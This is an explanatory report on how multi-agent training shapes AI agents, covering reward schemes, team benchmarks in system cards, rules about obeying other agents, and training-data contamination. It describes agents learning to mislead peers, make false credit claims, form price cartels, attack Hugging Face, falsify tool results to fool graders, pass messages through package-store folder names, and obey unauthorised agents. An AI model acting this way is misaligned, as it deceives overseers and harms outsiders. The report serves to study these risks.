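If training rewards A for its own output, A learns to keep the hint to itself, but the incentive is so slight that a small bonus for helping would change that. With a fully cooperative reward, based on total output, A learns to share the hint. With a competitive reward, based on A's lead over B, A learns to mislead B, even though this lowers A's own output.

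Credit-sharing schemes are meant to reward each agent for what it contributed. Suppose A's reward is its own output plus any part of B's output that a grader credits to A. The hint adds six units to B's output, so if the grader credits it to A with probability q, A's average reward for sharing is 9 + 6q, which is more than it gets for keeping the hint when q is above 1/6.

But A could withhold the hint and still claim credit for B's four units. If the grader believes the claim three-quarters of the time, A earns 10 + 4 × 0.75 = 13, while giving an honest hint that the grader notices half the time earns only 12. Anderson expects credit-sharing rewards to encourage agents to free-ride, make deceptive claims, and obscure their work so that others can't take credit for it.

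The cooperative reward looks best in the table partly because the table leaves out everyone except A and B. In the earlier pricing example, the three shops together earn 360 a day with a price floor of 14 and only 0.90 after a price war, so a reward for joint profit would favor the price floor. Customers would pay nearly all of the difference. A competitive reward would teach each shop to undercut the others, which is what the customers want. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also cooperated well while harming an outsider. Developers could subtract harm to outsiders from the reward, but only harms they have thought of and can measure.

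Cooperative training may also make agents harder to supervise. Anderson points out that agents with limited tokens and turns have a reason to write short messages, which people may find harder to read. The terse messages on the July board are consistent with this, though copies of one model with a shared problem might write tersely anyway.

One possible fix is to add another model that grades conduct, and OpenAI plans to use such graders throughout its reinforcement learning. Anderson doubts that this is enough, because if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, training may just make it subtler. The July agents tried to fool their grader. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs given to its graders and monitors. However, Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts they received. These were small, obvious tests, and the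 researchers can't rule out having missed subtler ones.

### Teamwork in the system cards

Anthropic's multi-agent tests for Opus 4.8 measured how well and how fast teams work. One test used BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions. Five copies of the model worked as peers, with one as the lead, and could message each other. The team answered 85.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 84.3% for a single agent, and took about a fifth of the time. It was typically three times as fast on the hardest questions but no faster on the easiest.

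In the other test, ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program from a compiled copy and its documentation. Three agents reached a score of 0.6 about 1.8 times as fast as one agent, but the final scores were close. The speedup generally required more tokens.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has sections on the same two tests. These are reasonable tests of a team of agents that share a goal, but they don't include unfamiliar, deceptive or competing agents. Unlike the Opus 4.8 card, the Opus 5 card has no section on Vending-Bench.

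In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls the model its most aligned to date on an automated audit, yet the model formed cartels in the Arena. In Anthropic's audits, another model usually plays the user and simulates the tools, so a model could do well on such an audit and still treat its competitors badly. This is one reason to run both kinds of test.

### Written rules for messages from other agents

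Developers also give models explicit rules about whom to obey. Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude should treat instructions from anyone who isn't one of its principals as information, not commands. Instructions in tool results, files and quoted text have no authority by default under OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document. An assignment on the July message board was only information under either rule, because the agents read it in the folder names of a package store.

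A subagent is supposed to obey its orchestrator, which is also a model and may write much as a peer would. A model trained extensively as a subagent could therefore learn to obey any agent that assigns work confidently. To avoid that, training would have to include requests from agents without authority and reward the model for declining some of them.

Anthropic's test of how well Claude follows its constitution provides little evidence about the effects of training models to interact with other agents, because none of its 15 dimensions is specifically about other agents. One dimension covers conflicts between the instructions of Anthropic, operators and users. An investigator model created about 1,000 conversations for each Claude model, and Opus 4.7 graded them on each dimension from −3 (clear violation) to +3 (complete alignment). Opus 4.8 was the best model or statistically tied with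 the best on all 15.

Meridian Labs, a non-profit organisation, and AISI ran Opus 4.8 through 346 scenarios with simulated users and tools. In a light review of the results, they found only one clear case of seriously concerning behaviour related to compromising AI safety measures, in which Opus 4.8 was following instructions from another AI system. A single case can't establish a pattern, but these rules should prevent this kind of failure.

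The instructions agents receive when they are used may matter as much as their training. OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure during the cybersecurity test when they ran with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The same comparison could show whether such instructions also stop agents from contacting or obeying each other.

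### Partners from outside the team

The training that developers have disclosed mostly involves teams of their own agents, and agents that succeed in those teams may not do as well with agents they didn't train with. Agents that train together can rely on arbitrary conventions. If there are five equally good ways to mark a file as taken, and each team settles on one at random, agents from the same team will always understand each other's marks, but agents from different teams will do so only one time in five. Their training scores would not show this problem.

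Developers could add simulated unfamiliar agents to the training, but models may recognise them as simulated. When AISI asked Opus 4.8 to tell real deployment data from synthetic versions of the same tasks, it was right 79% of the time. A model might learn to be careful with simulated agents but behave differently with real ones.

A better test would train a model with partners from several developers and then pair it with a model from a developer it had never encountered. A copy of the model without this training would do the same jobs for comparison. Researchers would need to score honesty and the refusal of improper requests as well as success on the job, because the case of Opus 4.8 suggests that some of these scores can rise while others fall.

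Anthropic argues that coordination doesn't emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning agents one at a time. It wants training environments with social pressures like those that shaped people. It says its models already understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests, but aren't disposed to act on this without prompting. An environment where agents meet repeatedly and remember each other's conduct could supply some of that pressure, because a bad reputation would hurt an agent in later interactions. But it could also teach agents to behave well only when others are likely to find out, so developers would need to test them with partners they will never meet again.

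### Agents' writing in later training data

Later models will learn from what today's agents write, even if developers do no further multi-agent training. Anderson thinks the Hugging Face incident will almost certainly appear in future training data. He doesn't expect a large effect, but he thinks each generation of models could become more inclined to form groups if such incidents recur.

Moltbook had 1.3 million posts up to early March. If they average 100 tokens each, they total 130 million tokens, or about one in every 115,000 tokens of a training set the size of Kimi K2.5's text data. That share is very small, but few older texts describe an agent that comes across a message board full of other agents, so these posts could have more influence in that situation than their share suggests. Opus 5's knowledge cutoff is May 2026, after these posts but before the July attack, though this doesn't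 show that Anthropic trained it on Moltbook posts.

Developers can filter out public text about an incident fairly easily. Text that models write for training is harder to filter, and Anthropic used such text for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model that has learned to seek out peers might pass on the tendency through text that never mentions it. OpenAI plans to filter synthetic data more strictly and to test the alignment of models that it uses to teach others. Testing those models seems more promising for this problem, because a filter has little to detect in text that looks harmless.

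Agents can also influence later models without their writing entering a dataset. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs read notes that other agents had left, and training then adjusted the model according to how well the agents did. Filtering documents can't prevent this, so developers would have to keep separate training attempts from writing to the same storage. That is difficult when agents can use folder names in a package store to leave each other messages.
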